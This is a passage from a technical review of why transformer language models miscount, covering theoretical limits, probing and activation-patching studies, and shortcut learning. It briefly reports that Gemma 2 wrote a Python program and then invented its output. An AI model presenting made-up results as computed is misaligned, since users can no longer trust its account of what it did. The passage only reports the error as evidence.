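Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove a related result for whole transformers. They compare an input of n tokens with the same input after its last token has been repeated once. The averages at the final position differ slightly between the two inputs, because the extra token takes a little weight from the others. As n grows, the weight on the extra token and the total shift in the other weights both go to zero, so the two averages approach each other. The rest of the layer magnifies differences only by a limited factor, so the next layer also starts from nearly equal vectors, and the same argument applies to every layer.

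For large enough n, the two final vectors are so close that the number format can't represent the difference. The network then gives both inputs the same answer, so at least one answer is wrong if the task is to count occurrences of the last token. Barbero and colleagues call this representational collapse.

They also measured it in Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, by comparing its final vectors for rows of ones that differ in length by one. At a length of about 50, the difference was close to the smallest the machine can represent. With varied digits, the vectors stayed apart for longer, though the gap still shrank as the input grew. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

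The match between that 50 and the median capacity of 50 items is probably a coincidence, since Gemma 7B is one small model and Dai and Fan's rows had a comma after every letter.

The theorem assumes that the positional signal fades to nothing as the distance between tokens grows. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that rotary encodings, a common type, may not always meet this condition. In place of a proof, they passed random vectors through a single untrained attention layer with several kinds of encoding, and the final vectors converged under all of them. A trained network could still concentrate its attention in ways that keep rows distinct. The theorem also doesn't give the length at which collapse sets in.

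The paper's behavioural tests are now mainly of historical interest. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to add up a string of ones, count the ones in a row of ones, count the ones in a mixture of ones and zeros, and count how often a word occurred in a sentence. Accuracy fell quickly with length, even when the model reasoned step by step with worked examples in the prompt. Once the string of ones had about 100 terms or more, Gemini was quite likely to answer 100, by far its most common answer. They took this as a sign that it was estimating.

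They also gave Gemini a row of ones with a single zero at the end and asked for the last digit. At around 300 digits it began to answer "one". Accuracy improved considerably when the prompt included a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1. The hint contains no information about the row, so information about the zero must still have been recoverable at that length.

Collapse should make a model confuse a row with one slightly longer or shorter, and many of the errors in Dai and Fan's scans are like that. But it would not make a model report a row of 297 as 197, because rows of those lengths are far easier to tell apart than rows of 297 and 298.

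### Counting one symbol among many

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (revised August 2026) studies a harder task than counting a row of identical symbols. The input contains different symbols, and the network has to report how many times the last symbol occurs in it. The relevant quantities are the input length n, the number m of different symbols that may occur, and the embedding dimension d.

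If d is at least m, each symbol can have its own direction. With three symbols and three dimensions, a becomes [1, 0, 0], b becomes [0, 1, 0] and c becomes [0, 0, 1]. For the input a a b a c, the vectors add up to [3, 1, 1], the count of each symbol. Yehudai and colleagues call this the histogram solution and prove that one layer with one attention operation is enough for it. Their construction is written as a sum, but attention produces the average, [0.6, 0.2, 0.2], so the network also has to find the length, 5, from a positional signal. The feed-forward layer, the small network that processes each position after attention, then picks out the entry for the symbol in question.

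If m is larger than d, the symbols' vectors cannot all be orthogonal. For example, the same three symbols could be represented in two dimensions, with a as [1, 0], b as [0, 1] and c as [0.6, 0.8]. The input a a a c c then adds up to [4.2, 1.6]. The entry for a is 4.2 instead of 3 because each c adds 0.6 to it.

Yehudai and colleagues prove that this interference is unavoidable for the histogram method. Once m is at least 2d, some pair of symbols overlaps by at least 1/√(2d − 1), however the vectors are arranged. If half the input is one symbol of that pair and half is the other, the reading is off by (n/2)/√(2d − 1). The error is of order √n when the input is as long as the embedding dimension. With d = 4,096, an input of 4,096 tokens gives an error of about 23 on a true count of 2,048. At a length of 100, the error is about half an item, just enough to make the rounded count wrong.

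A second construction, CountAttend, avoids the interference by ignoring the other symbols:

1. The last token compares itself with every token in the input. Tokens that match it get a high score T, and the others get a score near 0.
2. Attention turns the scores into weights in proportion to e raised to the score. If c tokens match, each gets e^T/(c·e^T + n − c), which is very close to 1/c when T is large. For three matches among twelve tokens and T = 10, the weight is 0.3333.
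3. A tag that only the last position carries lets the network read this weight as a number.
4. The feed-forward layer turns 1/c back into c.

This works even if d is only a little larger than the logarithm of m, so crowded embeddings don't prevent it. The last step, however, needs a wide feed-forward layer. Such a layer computes a function made of straight segments, and each unit can add only about one bend. The curve 1/x is so steep near zero that the layer needs a bend for roughly every three counts, so its width has to grow in proportion to n. The paper's construction uses four units for each possible count, which amounts to a table with one entry per answer.

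The proof covers a standard feed-forward layer with one row of hidden units, but a network could divide the conversion among several layers. Even a single layer of 16,384 units, four times an embedding dimension of 4,096, has room for a table of counts up to about 4,000, so a shortage of units doesn't explain why a model miscounts fifty items.

### A lower bound that says little about large models

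The histogram and CountAttend are only two methods, and a network might use some other. Theorem 4.5 in the paper therefore applies to transformers of any depth, provided that their parameters are not too large. It considers inputs made of N copies of one symbol followed by a symbol to count. Take the two symbols whose embeddings lie closest together, and build two inputs that end in the same symbol. In one of them the N copies match it, and in the other they are its near-twin. The right answers differ by N. But the network receives almost the same numbers in both cases, so its outputs can differ only as far as its parameters magnify small differences. For at least one such input, the error is at least

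N/2 − (H·K₁·K₂)^L · R/(m^(1/d) − 1).

L is the number of layers, and H is the number of attention heads, the separate attention operations within a layer. K₁ and K₂ limit how much the attention and feed-forward steps can magnify a difference, and R is the greatest length of an embedding vector.

The direction in which this bound moves is easy to get wrong. With d fixed, m^(1/d) grows with the number of symbols, so the subtracted term shrinks and the guaranteed error rises towards N/2. The paper's comment on the formula has m^(1/d) approaching 1 as m increases, which is backwards. It approaches 1 as d increases, and then the subtracted term becomes enormous and the bound becomes empty. Here is the factor 1/(m^(1/d) − 1) for several sizes:

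| Embedding dimension d | 32 symbols | 200,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.1 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 18 | 4.8 |
| 4,096 | 1,181 | 335 |

The bottom right corner is about the size of a large language model. Even if the rest of the subtracted term were 1, the bound would be uninformative until N passed 670. In a real model the rest is far larger. If each of 32 layers doubled differences, N would have to reach about 2.9 trillion. The proof also assumes evenly spread attention and no positional signals, but a counting network could use both uneven attention and positional signals.

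A row of asterisks is the easy case. The difficulty in the theorem comes from distinguishing the symbol in the row from a nearly identical one, and a row of one known symbol contains nothing to confuse it with.

Yehudai and colleagues also study a task in which the network must output the count of the most frequent symbol. For one layer with H heads and p-bit numbers, they prove that d·H·p must grow at least in proportion to n or m, whichever is smaller. Suppose the first half of the input lists one set of items and the second half lists another. The highest count is 2 if the sets share an item and 1 if they don't. The network can distinguish these cases only by passing enough information about the first half through its attention heads. The argument fails for deeper networks because all n positions then pass information to the next layer.

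For deeper networks, they show instead that the output must be very sensitive to its input, by an amount that grows with m^(1/d). In the abstract, they describe this as parameters that "scale polynomially" and conclude that exact counting is practically unlearnable. But the power is 1/d, so with d = 4,096, doubling the number of symbols multiplies m^(1/d) by only 1.0002. The theorem is therefore a meaningful constraint for small networks, where d is a few dozen at most.

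### Small networks and small language models

The paper's experiments mostly use networks of that size. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with embedding dimensions of 16, 32 and 64, on sequences of 50, 100 and 200 tokens, with between 16 and 512 different symbols. Each network saw about 1.5 million sequences. The error grew as they added symbols, and once there were many more symbols than dimensions, the networks did no better than a program that always guesses the average count. Larger embeddings, more layers and more heads all postponed this. The abstract describes a sharp drop in accuracy at d = m, but the text reports a steady decline that is slower with larger embeddings.

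These results agree with the theory but cannot confirm it by themselves. CountAttend exists for every network size in the experiments, so some of the networks may have been able to represent a solution that training didn't find.

In another experiment, they trained networks on sequences of 50 tokens with 32 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 400. The error rose sharply once the sequences were longer than those in training. Part of the reason may be that the networks, according to the appendix, learned a separate vector for each position, and training on 50 tokens never adjusts the vectors for later positions. The researchers note a similar problem with symbols missing from training, whose embeddings remain untrained noise. When they replaced the learned embeddings with fixed random vectors, or with vectors that treat each symbol as a number on a line, the networks did count unseen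 symbols.

Finally, they gave four language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters short arrays of numbers and asked how often one number occurred, requiring an immediate answer. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B got much worse as the arrays grew. Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini did far better, though their errors also rose with length. The researchers attribute the better results to training on code, mathematics and synthetic logic problems. They tested only ten arrays per setting, none longer than 30 items.

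Yehudai and colleagues interpret the rising errors as the "ultimate architectural limit" of the transformer, but their own theory doesn't support this. The arrays contained at most eight different numbers, which fit easily into embeddings of two or three thousand dimensions. The difference between Qwen and Llama, which have similar designs, also points to training.

Even when Gemma 2 could write out its reasoning, its counting got worse as the arrays got longer. Sometimes it wrote a short Python program and then made up the program's output, in one case giving 10 instead of 11. In another case it went through the array item by item, wrote down a 2 that wasn't there, and counted 7 instead of 6.

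### Fixed depth and the order of steps

All these results concern particular constructions or bounded parameters. A more general limit follows from the fixed number of layers, and computer scientists state it by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit here is a diagram of simple gates, each of which takes some bits and returns one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output.

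A threshold gate tests whether at least k of its input bits are 1, or whether at most k are. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a fixed depth and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Numbering the positions takes roughly that much precision, which is 20 binary digits for a million tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the same limit for precision far beyond anything practical.

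Transformers have this limit because they do so much in parallel. A longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design will have a similar limit. Their theorem doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output, as in a chain of thought.

Counting is within the limit. A circuit can check whether a row of bits contains exactly seven ones with one gate for "at least seven", one for "at most seven", and a third that requires both. Repeating this for every possible total from 0 to 1,000 takes 3,003 gates for a row of a thousand bits, and the signal passes through only two of them. The circuit reads all the bits at once and keeps no running total. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that transformers can't count, and it weakens the claim by Zhang, Cao and You that they cannot do so by internal computation. It doesn't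 prove that they can, since it only sets an upper limit on what they can compute. The evidence that they can comes from constructions like CountAttend.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that if a network computes each state from the one before, each new state has to sit in a higher layer than the last. A 60-layer network that followed the pencil procedure from the beginning of the report, adding one per asterisk, would run out of layers by the sixtieth asterisk. It can avoid this only if it can do the whole chain of updates in a single step. This is possible for counting because all the updates are the same and a threshold gate can add them at once.

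Some state-tracking tasks probably have no such collapse. Suppose five objects stand in a row and each instruction rearranges them. The order of the instructions matters, because swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different result from doing those swaps in the opposite order. Theorists believe that following an arbitrary sequence of such rearrangements lies outside TC⁰, so that no fixed number of layers would be enough for every length, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that separates two classes of algebraic computation, but Lance Fortnow explains in the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional classes like TC⁰.

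Even if the belief is right, it matters little for sequences of ordinary length. A network can combine rearrangements in pairs, just as it can add ones in pairs, so a thousand steps take about ten rounds. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for any task with a fixed number of states. They add that the proof shows how to construct such a network but not whether a network could learn the solution. Large language models have dozens of layers, so their depth would allow them to follow fairly long sequences.

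The number five also matters because threshold circuits of fixed depth can track rearrangements of four or fewer objects. Dai and Fan's test swapped only four objects, so the models lost track on a task that lies inside TC⁰.

### Which failures a limit could explain

Limits on what a model can represent could explain some mistakes on very long inputs. If a model has to count several hundred identical tokens in one pass, and it relies on something like the 1/(n + 1) share in a 16-bit format, it won't be able to distinguish rows of nearly equal length, so its count will be off by a few. More training will help only if the model finds another method. Long sequences of order-dependent updates could also require more layers than the model has.

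The failures at a few dozen items don't look like the result of these bounds. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, counted almost twice as far with the Greek α as with the letter a. Its layers, embedding dimension and precision were the same in both cases, so the design can support a much longer count than the model manages with a. Claude Sonnet 5 lost most of its counting capacity when section signs replaced the commas between items, though none of the bounds depends on the separator.

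Fine-tuning gives the clearest case. Conde and colleagues nearly eliminated GPT-4o's errors in counting r's by changing its parameters but not its design. That design could therefore already represent the right answers for almost all of their test words, given suitable parameters.

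## What trained networks carry inside when they count

GPT-4o's design allows more accurate counting than the model managed before fine-tuning, so the next question is what trained parameters compute. A forward pass produces a vector, called an activation, for every token at every layer. Researchers who have a model's parameters can record these activations while the model processes a row. They can also change them partway through and see whether the answer changes.

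### Reading and editing activations

A linear readout, or probe, is a formula that estimates some quantity from an activation. For a count it has the form

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + b,

where h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the activation. Researchers record activations for many rows of known length, choose the weights w and the constant b that give the best estimates, and test the formula on rows they left out. They often report R², the share of the variation in the true count that the estimates account for. It is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always giving the average.

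The formula must be tested on rows that were left out when it was fitted. An activation in a large model has thousands of numbers, so a formula with as many weights can reproduce any list of fifty counts, even if the activations are noise. Dai and Fan therefore left out whole counts, so the formula they tested on rows of 23 items was fitted without any rows of 23.

An accurate probe shows that the count can be computed from the activation, but the model may not use it. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, [12, 5], where the first is always the count, and the next layer multiplies that number by zero. A probe will recover the count without error, but the model's answer won't depend on it. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the count. In a row of identical items, the position of the last item determines the count, so a network that only records positions will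 appear to count.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the quantity. Researchers may set part of an activation to zero, shift it along the direction the probe found, or replace it with the activation from another input, a technique called activation patching. If a model processing a row of 12 items answers 15 after receiving activations from a row of 15, its answer depends on something in those activations. A large enough change in any direction will disturb the answer, so careful experiments compare the intervention with a random change of the same size.

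### Counting in small transformers

In *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained networks small enough to analyze in detail. In their histogram task, the network must output, for each token, the number of times its symbol occurs in the input. For the input a a b a c, the correct output is 3, 3, 1, 3, 1. The networks learned two kinds of solution, both close to ones that Yehudai and colleagues designed by hand.

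In relation-based counting, as in CountAttend, attention compares each token with the others, and the matches add up to a single number that grows with the count. The feed-forward layer only has to convert this number into an answer, and one hidden unit can be enough to do so. An embedding dimension at least as large as the number of different symbols helps because it prevents false matches.

In inventory-based counting, as in the histogram solution, attention gives every position the same mixture of tokens, and the feed-forward layer picks out the entry for the symbol at that position. This layer needs about one hidden unit per symbol, so its parameters in effect list the whole alphabet.

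A network's design restricts which solution it can use. Relation-based counting requires attention weights computed by comparing vectors. If those weights add up to 1, a start token helps the network recover the number of matches. A feed-forward layer with fewer hidden units than symbols is too small to hold an inventory.

A probe would also find counts in the inventory that the network doesn't use. For example, the mixture at the position of an a includes the number of c's, which the network needs only at the c's. Neither solution keeps a running total, since each position gets its count from all the tokens at once.

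### Line lengths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed account of counting in a large language model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width, as emails, source code and court rulings often are. To predict a break, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the usual line width and the length of the next word, none of which its tokens show directly. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

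A linear probe on an early layer estimates the number of characters since the last break with an R² of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, something like a helix, rather than a straight line. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The researchers argue that 150 counts along a straight line would either crowd together or need vectors of very different lengths. A curve through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about equally long.

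The model builds its count of characters in the line from the lengths of the tokens. Several attention heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by about four characters and correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Each head covers a different stretch of the line. The sum of five of these heads' outputs predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97. Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines and respond when few characters remain. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

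The researchers confirmed by intervention that the model uses this count. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a passage whose last line had reached 42 characters, swapping in the average activations for other counts changed whether the model predicted a line break.

This count is approximate. A probe that predicts the exact number of characters is typically off by about five, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute partly to noise in the count itself. An error of that size affects line breaking only when the next word barely fits or barely doesn't, but it makes the answer wrong when the task is to count a row of asterisks. The training text also helps more with line breaking, since every line of fixed-width text lets training correct the model's estimate, whereas a border of asterisks comes without a total.

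Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same signal in open-weight models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. Where the table gives a range, it covers all the sizes they tested in that model's family:

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly (%) | R² of the best probe | Layer of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9 | 0.868 | 11 |
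| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8 | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1 | 0.744 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9 to 75.1 | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3 to 19.7 | 0.363 | 6 |

Most of these models carry a character count that a probe can read, though usually somewhat later in the network than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Probe accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model predicts line breaks. The probe does slightly better on the smaller Pythia than on the larger one, but the larger one gets nearly twice as many line breaks right. Gemma 3 4B has one of the weakest probe results but belongs to a family that predicts breaks well. The largest GPT-2 gets far fewer breaks right than Pythia 410M, a smaller model, and Sinii and Balagansky attribute this to training text. They ran no interventions, so their results don't show which of these models use the count.

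### A counter for short lists

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, studied lists like "apple, apple, apple", mainly in the open-weight model Qwen2.5 7B. They copied the activations of one list item into a short separate prompt that asks for a count, replacing those of its only item. The model's answer shows which number the copied activations carry. In a list of nine identical words, activations from the third item led the model to answer 3 with probability 1.00, and those from the ninth led it to answer 9 with probability 0.84. When the words were all different, the signal faded after the third item, and the ninth item's activations produced the answer 9 with probability only 0.12.

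In another experiment they copied the last *k* items of one list over the first *k* items of another. Suppose the first list has six items, the second has five, and *k* is 2. The second list still has five items, but its first two now carry the numbers 5 and 6, and the remaining three continue with 7, 8 and 9. The model tends to answer 9, or in general

first list + second list − *k*.

The number at each item depends on the number before it, as in counting by hand. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch to the predicted answer, the effect scored 0.9 when the question came before the list. It scored only 0.16 when the question came after the list, and the model processed the items before it had the task.

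Much of this counter is in the activations at the commas. The third comma encodes the number 4, the position of the item that follows it. When Hasani and colleagues overwrote every comma's activations with those of the first comma, performance fell by 0.75 for identical items and by 0.97 for different ones. This may help explain why changing the separator can remove most of a model's counting capacity. A solid row of asterisks has no separators for the model to use.

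The counter also resets when other items interrupt the run, though usually not when only one does. After two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the last apple carries a count of 4, although there are six in total.

Hasani and colleagues found that small numbers become readable in early layers and larger ones only in deeper layers. In a 28-layer network, the numbers 1 to 9 appeared between roughly layers 5 and 16. They conclude that depth limits how far a model can count. Dai and Fan's results fit poorly with a limit of one item per layer or fewer, because all six open-weight models they examined count reliably to at least 28, and the shallowest has 24 layers.

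### Answers that change in the last layers

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) argues that models compute the right count and then lose it. The researchers asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the base models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. But a probe on the last token of the word recovered the letter's count more than 80% of the time at most layers, even for words it was not trained on. In Qwen2.5 3B, the only model for which they compared positions, the probe's accuracy was consistently below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

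Datta and colleagues followed the answer through the network with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to show roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. The last layers moved probability away from the right count and towards a default answer. For Qwen2.5 3B the default is nearly always 1, and the final layer raised its probability by about 30%. Larger models and models trained further as chatbots showed the same pattern. They call the parts responsible negative circuits.

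That last analysis covers only prompts the model got wrong. On those prompts, a wrong answer has to be ahead by the end, so the result shows where it takes the lead but does not show that the model had settled on the right count earlier.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a similar late change for a list of ten repetitions of "apple". Llama 3.2 1B always answers 8 and Llama 3.2 3B always answers 14. Probes recover the true count with an R² above 0.99 in most layers of both models, but a late feed-forward step writes the wrong number. Venkatesh concludes that this step overwrites a correct count.

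The logit lens gives this some support in the 3B model, where 10 replaces 14 as the leading number for two late layers before 14 returns. In the 1B model, the leading number just before the supposed overwriting is 12, so one wrong answer replaces another. The probes also use only 13 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 words, in which the count and the length of the list always rise together.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, offers a geometric explanation for miscounting. A transformer scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing the final activation with a row of numbers for that token. In Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral models, the direction along which a probe reads the count is almost at right angles to the rows for the digits, so moving the activation along it barely changes the digits' scores. Retraining only the nine digit rows of Qwen3 8B raised accuracy from 13.7%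 to 60.7% when the model could choose only among digits, but accuracy in free generation was 0%. Adjusting the attention weights instead gave 83.1% in free generation.

Near-right angles are unsurprising here, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The cosine between two directions is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. For random directions in this space it is typically about 0.016 in size, and Garcia's largest value is 0.032. Garcia's main probes also read an average over the tokens that name the animals in question, so the researcher had already picked out the items for the probe. The success with attention weights suggests that much of the trouble arises before the output step, when the model moves the count from the items to the place where it answers.

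### Rows beyond the counting capacity

These studies use short lists and mostly small models. Dai and Fan tested six open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on rows both below and above each model's counting capacity, and required them to answer immediately. They probed the last token of the prompt at four depths, from a quarter of the way through the network to the final layer.

Below capacity, probes could read the count at every depth, with an R² between 0.94 and 0.999. Their rounded estimates were exactly right most often in the early layers, where the best probe for each model matched the true count in 69% to 96% of rows. In three models, the best probe was right about as often as the model itself, and in the other three it was right considerably more often. By the last layer, the share of exact estimates had dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points.

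In the normal range, the estimate rises by 1 for each added item. Between the capacity and a length 20% beyond it, the estimate from the earliest probed layer rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 per item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth, while the estimate from the last layer fell by 0.33 to 1.69 per item. So the early layers still carry a weak signal of size, but the later ones no longer convert it into a number. This differs from representational collapse, in which the final vectors for neighbouring rows merge, because merging would make the estimate level off rather than fall.

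The researchers had fitted these probes to shorter rows. If the activations follow a curve, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear readout could start to fall at a bend even though the activations still encoded the count in another form. But past capacity, no probe gave the exact count more than 11% of the time, and the models' own answers were exact more often than that.

Dai and Fan then moved the activation at the last token of the prompt along the probe's direction to match other counts, at all four depths. The answers almost never changed, even though the edits were large and the models could count rows of these lengths. When they instead replaced the whole last-layer activation with one from another row, the models produced the first token of that row's answer in 20 out of 20 trials each. So the answer depends on a different part of the activation from the one the probe reads. The models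 use the same part when they merely copy a number from the prompt, so it seems to serve for writing numbers in general.

Earlier in the network, the count signal does matter in some models. Dai and Fan shifted it at all item positions from a chosen point in the row onwards, by up to eight items in either direction, and measured how far the answer moved for each item of the shift. A value of 1 would mean that the answer followed the edit completely:

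| Model | Below capacity | Random edit of the same size | Beyond capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.43 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

An edit that shifts the count by eight items moves Gemma's answer by about four. The three models that respond to the edit respond in the middle of the network. In the other three, the relevant layers may lie between the four depths Dai and Fan tested, or the count may affect the answer by a route the edit doesn't change. Beyond capacity, the edit has almost no effect in any model.

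The strongest evidence comes from transplanting activations between rows. Suppose a model processes a row of 20 items, and researchers replace the activations of its last eight items with those from the end of a row of 30. They leave the text unchanged, then add three more items. A model that takes its count from the text should answer 23, and one that continues from the transplanted activations should answer 33. In gpt-oss-20b, the answer matched the transplanted count exactly in 10 of 13 cases and was within one of it in 12. Gemma 4 26B, which needed a window of twelve items, matched it in 9 of 20 cases, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Transplanting one, two or four items did not have this effect in gpt-oss-20b, so the count is spread over the last stretch of the row.

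Dai and Fan tried the same operation on Gemma 4 26B, using histories in which objects change places. They transplanted activations from a history with a different first swap but the same last one. The model then gave the location from the other history in 28% to 59% of the affected questions, compared with 13% to 39% when they put back its own activations. It still reported the first swap correctly every time. Some of these differences are small, and the experiment covers only one model, but it suggests that this kind of running record isn't limited to counting.

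They also looked for digits stored separately, which would fit Gemini 3.7 Flash's tendency to lose a hundred while keeping the units. In the later layers of three of the six models, a probe could read the last digit 61% to 85% of the time. Editing a repeating signal that tracks the last digit changed the answer in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, never to the intended number. Gemini's parameters aren't public, so nobody outside Google can run the test on the model that makes the error.

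### No running count, or an approximate one

These findings are relevant to two explanations of a miscount. A model may keep no running count and get its number another way, such as from the length of the text. Or it may keep an approximate count but fail to turn it into an exact answer.

Several results are compatible with models keeping no running count. The small transformers get every total in one step, and Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates line length by adding the output of several heads. A probe can't show whether a model keeps a running count when count and position coincide, so Dai and Fan also used sequences that mix the target item with others. The count and the total length were readable along separate, mostly near-perpendicular directions, so the probes were not simply measuring length. But the best estimates were exact in only 19% to 29% of cases, and the models' immediate answers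 were right in 10% to 48%, though the counts were far below the models' capacities for uniform rows.

After a transplant, the answer continued from a number that appeared nowhere in the text, which is much harder to explain without a running count. Position alone can't explain this, because transplanting activations from a row with the same count but a different position in the prompt left the answer unchanged in all eight trials with gpt-oss-20b. Below capacity, an approximate running count is the better explanation for the three models that respond to transplants. For the other three, there is evidence only that the count can be read from their activations.

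There is some evidence that models hold the exact count of short lists but fail to output it. When Llama 3.2 3B miscounts ten apples, for example, the right number briefly leads in the late layers. For rows past capacity, Dai and Fan's probes found no exact count at any depth, so the six models seem to have none to output. Retraining the output step might therefore correct a model that miscounts ten apples, but to count longer rows, these models would need parameters that keep a more precise count.

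## Learning a procedure from inputs and answers alone

Models that lose count at fifty items need different parameters to count further, and they get their parameters from training. Suppose developers train a network on rows of asterisks paired with their totals, all of them correct. One argument predicts that the network will count well where it has seen many rows and unreliably elsewhere. It has four steps:

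1. A finite set of input-answer pairs fits many functions, and only one of them is counting.
2. A low error rate on more pairs of the same kind doesn't reveal which function the network has learned.
3. The network's inductive bias decides. This is the tendency of a particular design and training method to settle on some of the functions that fit the data and not on others. In transformers it often favours shortcuts, which give right answers on the training range without the intended procedure.
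4. Ordinary text contains many answers and few intermediate states, so it seldom corrects a shortcut.

### Two functions that agree up to 50

Suppose the training rows have between 1 and 50 asterisks. The functions

f(n) = n and g(n) = min(n, 50)

give the same answer for every one of them. For a row of 51, f gives 51 and g gives 50, and from there on g answers 50 to everything. A million more rows of up to 50 asterisks would not separate them. Rows of up to 60 would rule out g but not min(n, 60). The training software can't separate them either, since it works out the penalty only from the rows it has. A network that computes f perfectly and one that computes g perfectly both have a penalty of zero, which leaves nothing to correct.

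A function like g is plausible. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) points out that transformers trained in the usual way do not treat any input token as special. Something similar should hold for answers. If each answer is a single token, then to an untrained network "51" is no closer to "50" than "giraffe" is. Training on shorter rows never rewards the answer 51, and lowers its probability along with those of all the other wrong answers. A language model has learned from other text that 51 follows 50, but it may not use this knowledge when it totals a row.

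### Equal loss, different behaviour

Developers normally check a network on examples they kept out of training. This usually works because, according to statistical learning theory, a learner that does well on enough random examples will probably do well on new examples from the same source. But if the test rows also have at most 50 asterisks, f and g both score 100%.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, demonstrated this with a small artificial language. Its strings, such as aaabbb, obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers trained a transformer on such strings and then gave it prompts that break the order rule, such as abaa. A network that had learned the number rule separately would add two b's to make the counts equal.

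The trained network made the numbers match in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, while untrained networks never did. The researchers trained two more networks with an extra signal on these unusual prompts. The signal was helpful for one and misleading for the other. All three networks reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings but differed widely on the unusual prompts.

The loss can't detect the difference because training minimises, in effect, the distance between the true distribution of text p and the network's distribution q. The usual measure of this distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

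Σ p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x)),

with one term for each possible string x. A string that never occurs has p(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, whatever the network does with it.

Rare strings add very little to the average loss. Suppose one training row in 10,000 has more than 50 asterisks, and the network gives the right total for those rows a probability of 0.01. Its loss on each of them is 4.6, but the average loss over all rows rises by less than 0.0005. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. A model can lack this ability and still be arbitrarily close to a model that has it.

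### Parity by way of a total

The 43.7% figure shows that a transformer's inductive bias sometimes leads to the general rule. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) show how it can also lead to other solutions. They trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 state-tracking tasks, including parity, using random sequences of 100 symbols. Each network saw at most a million sequences, a tiny share of those possible. On new sequences of the same kind, the best networks were over 99% accurate on every task, although training was unstable and these figures are for the best of 20 runs.

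With at most 16 layers, these networks couldn't use one layer per update. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as any solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the sequence length. Such a shortcut can still be exact, as when items are added in pairs. Parity needs only one layer, in which attention adds up the ones and the feed-forward part turns the total into "odd" or "even".

But a standard feed-forward layer has no general way to tell odd totals from even ones, so it must learn the answer for each total. Each symbol in the training sequences was equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, so the total for all 100 symbols would be between 35 and 65 in 99.8% of cases, and a total of 80 would practically never occur. When the researchers changed the proportion of ones in the test sequences, accuracy fell, especially for totals that were rare in training. One possible explanation they offer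 is that the networks count the ones and then convert the count to odd or even, but they did not examine the networks' internals to confirm it.

An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no errors on the same tests. It can solve the task by reading one symbol at a time and switching between two states, so it doesn't need to keep a total. The transformers seem to have turned this two-state task into one with a hundred states, most of which were missing from the training data. They also failed on longer sequences.

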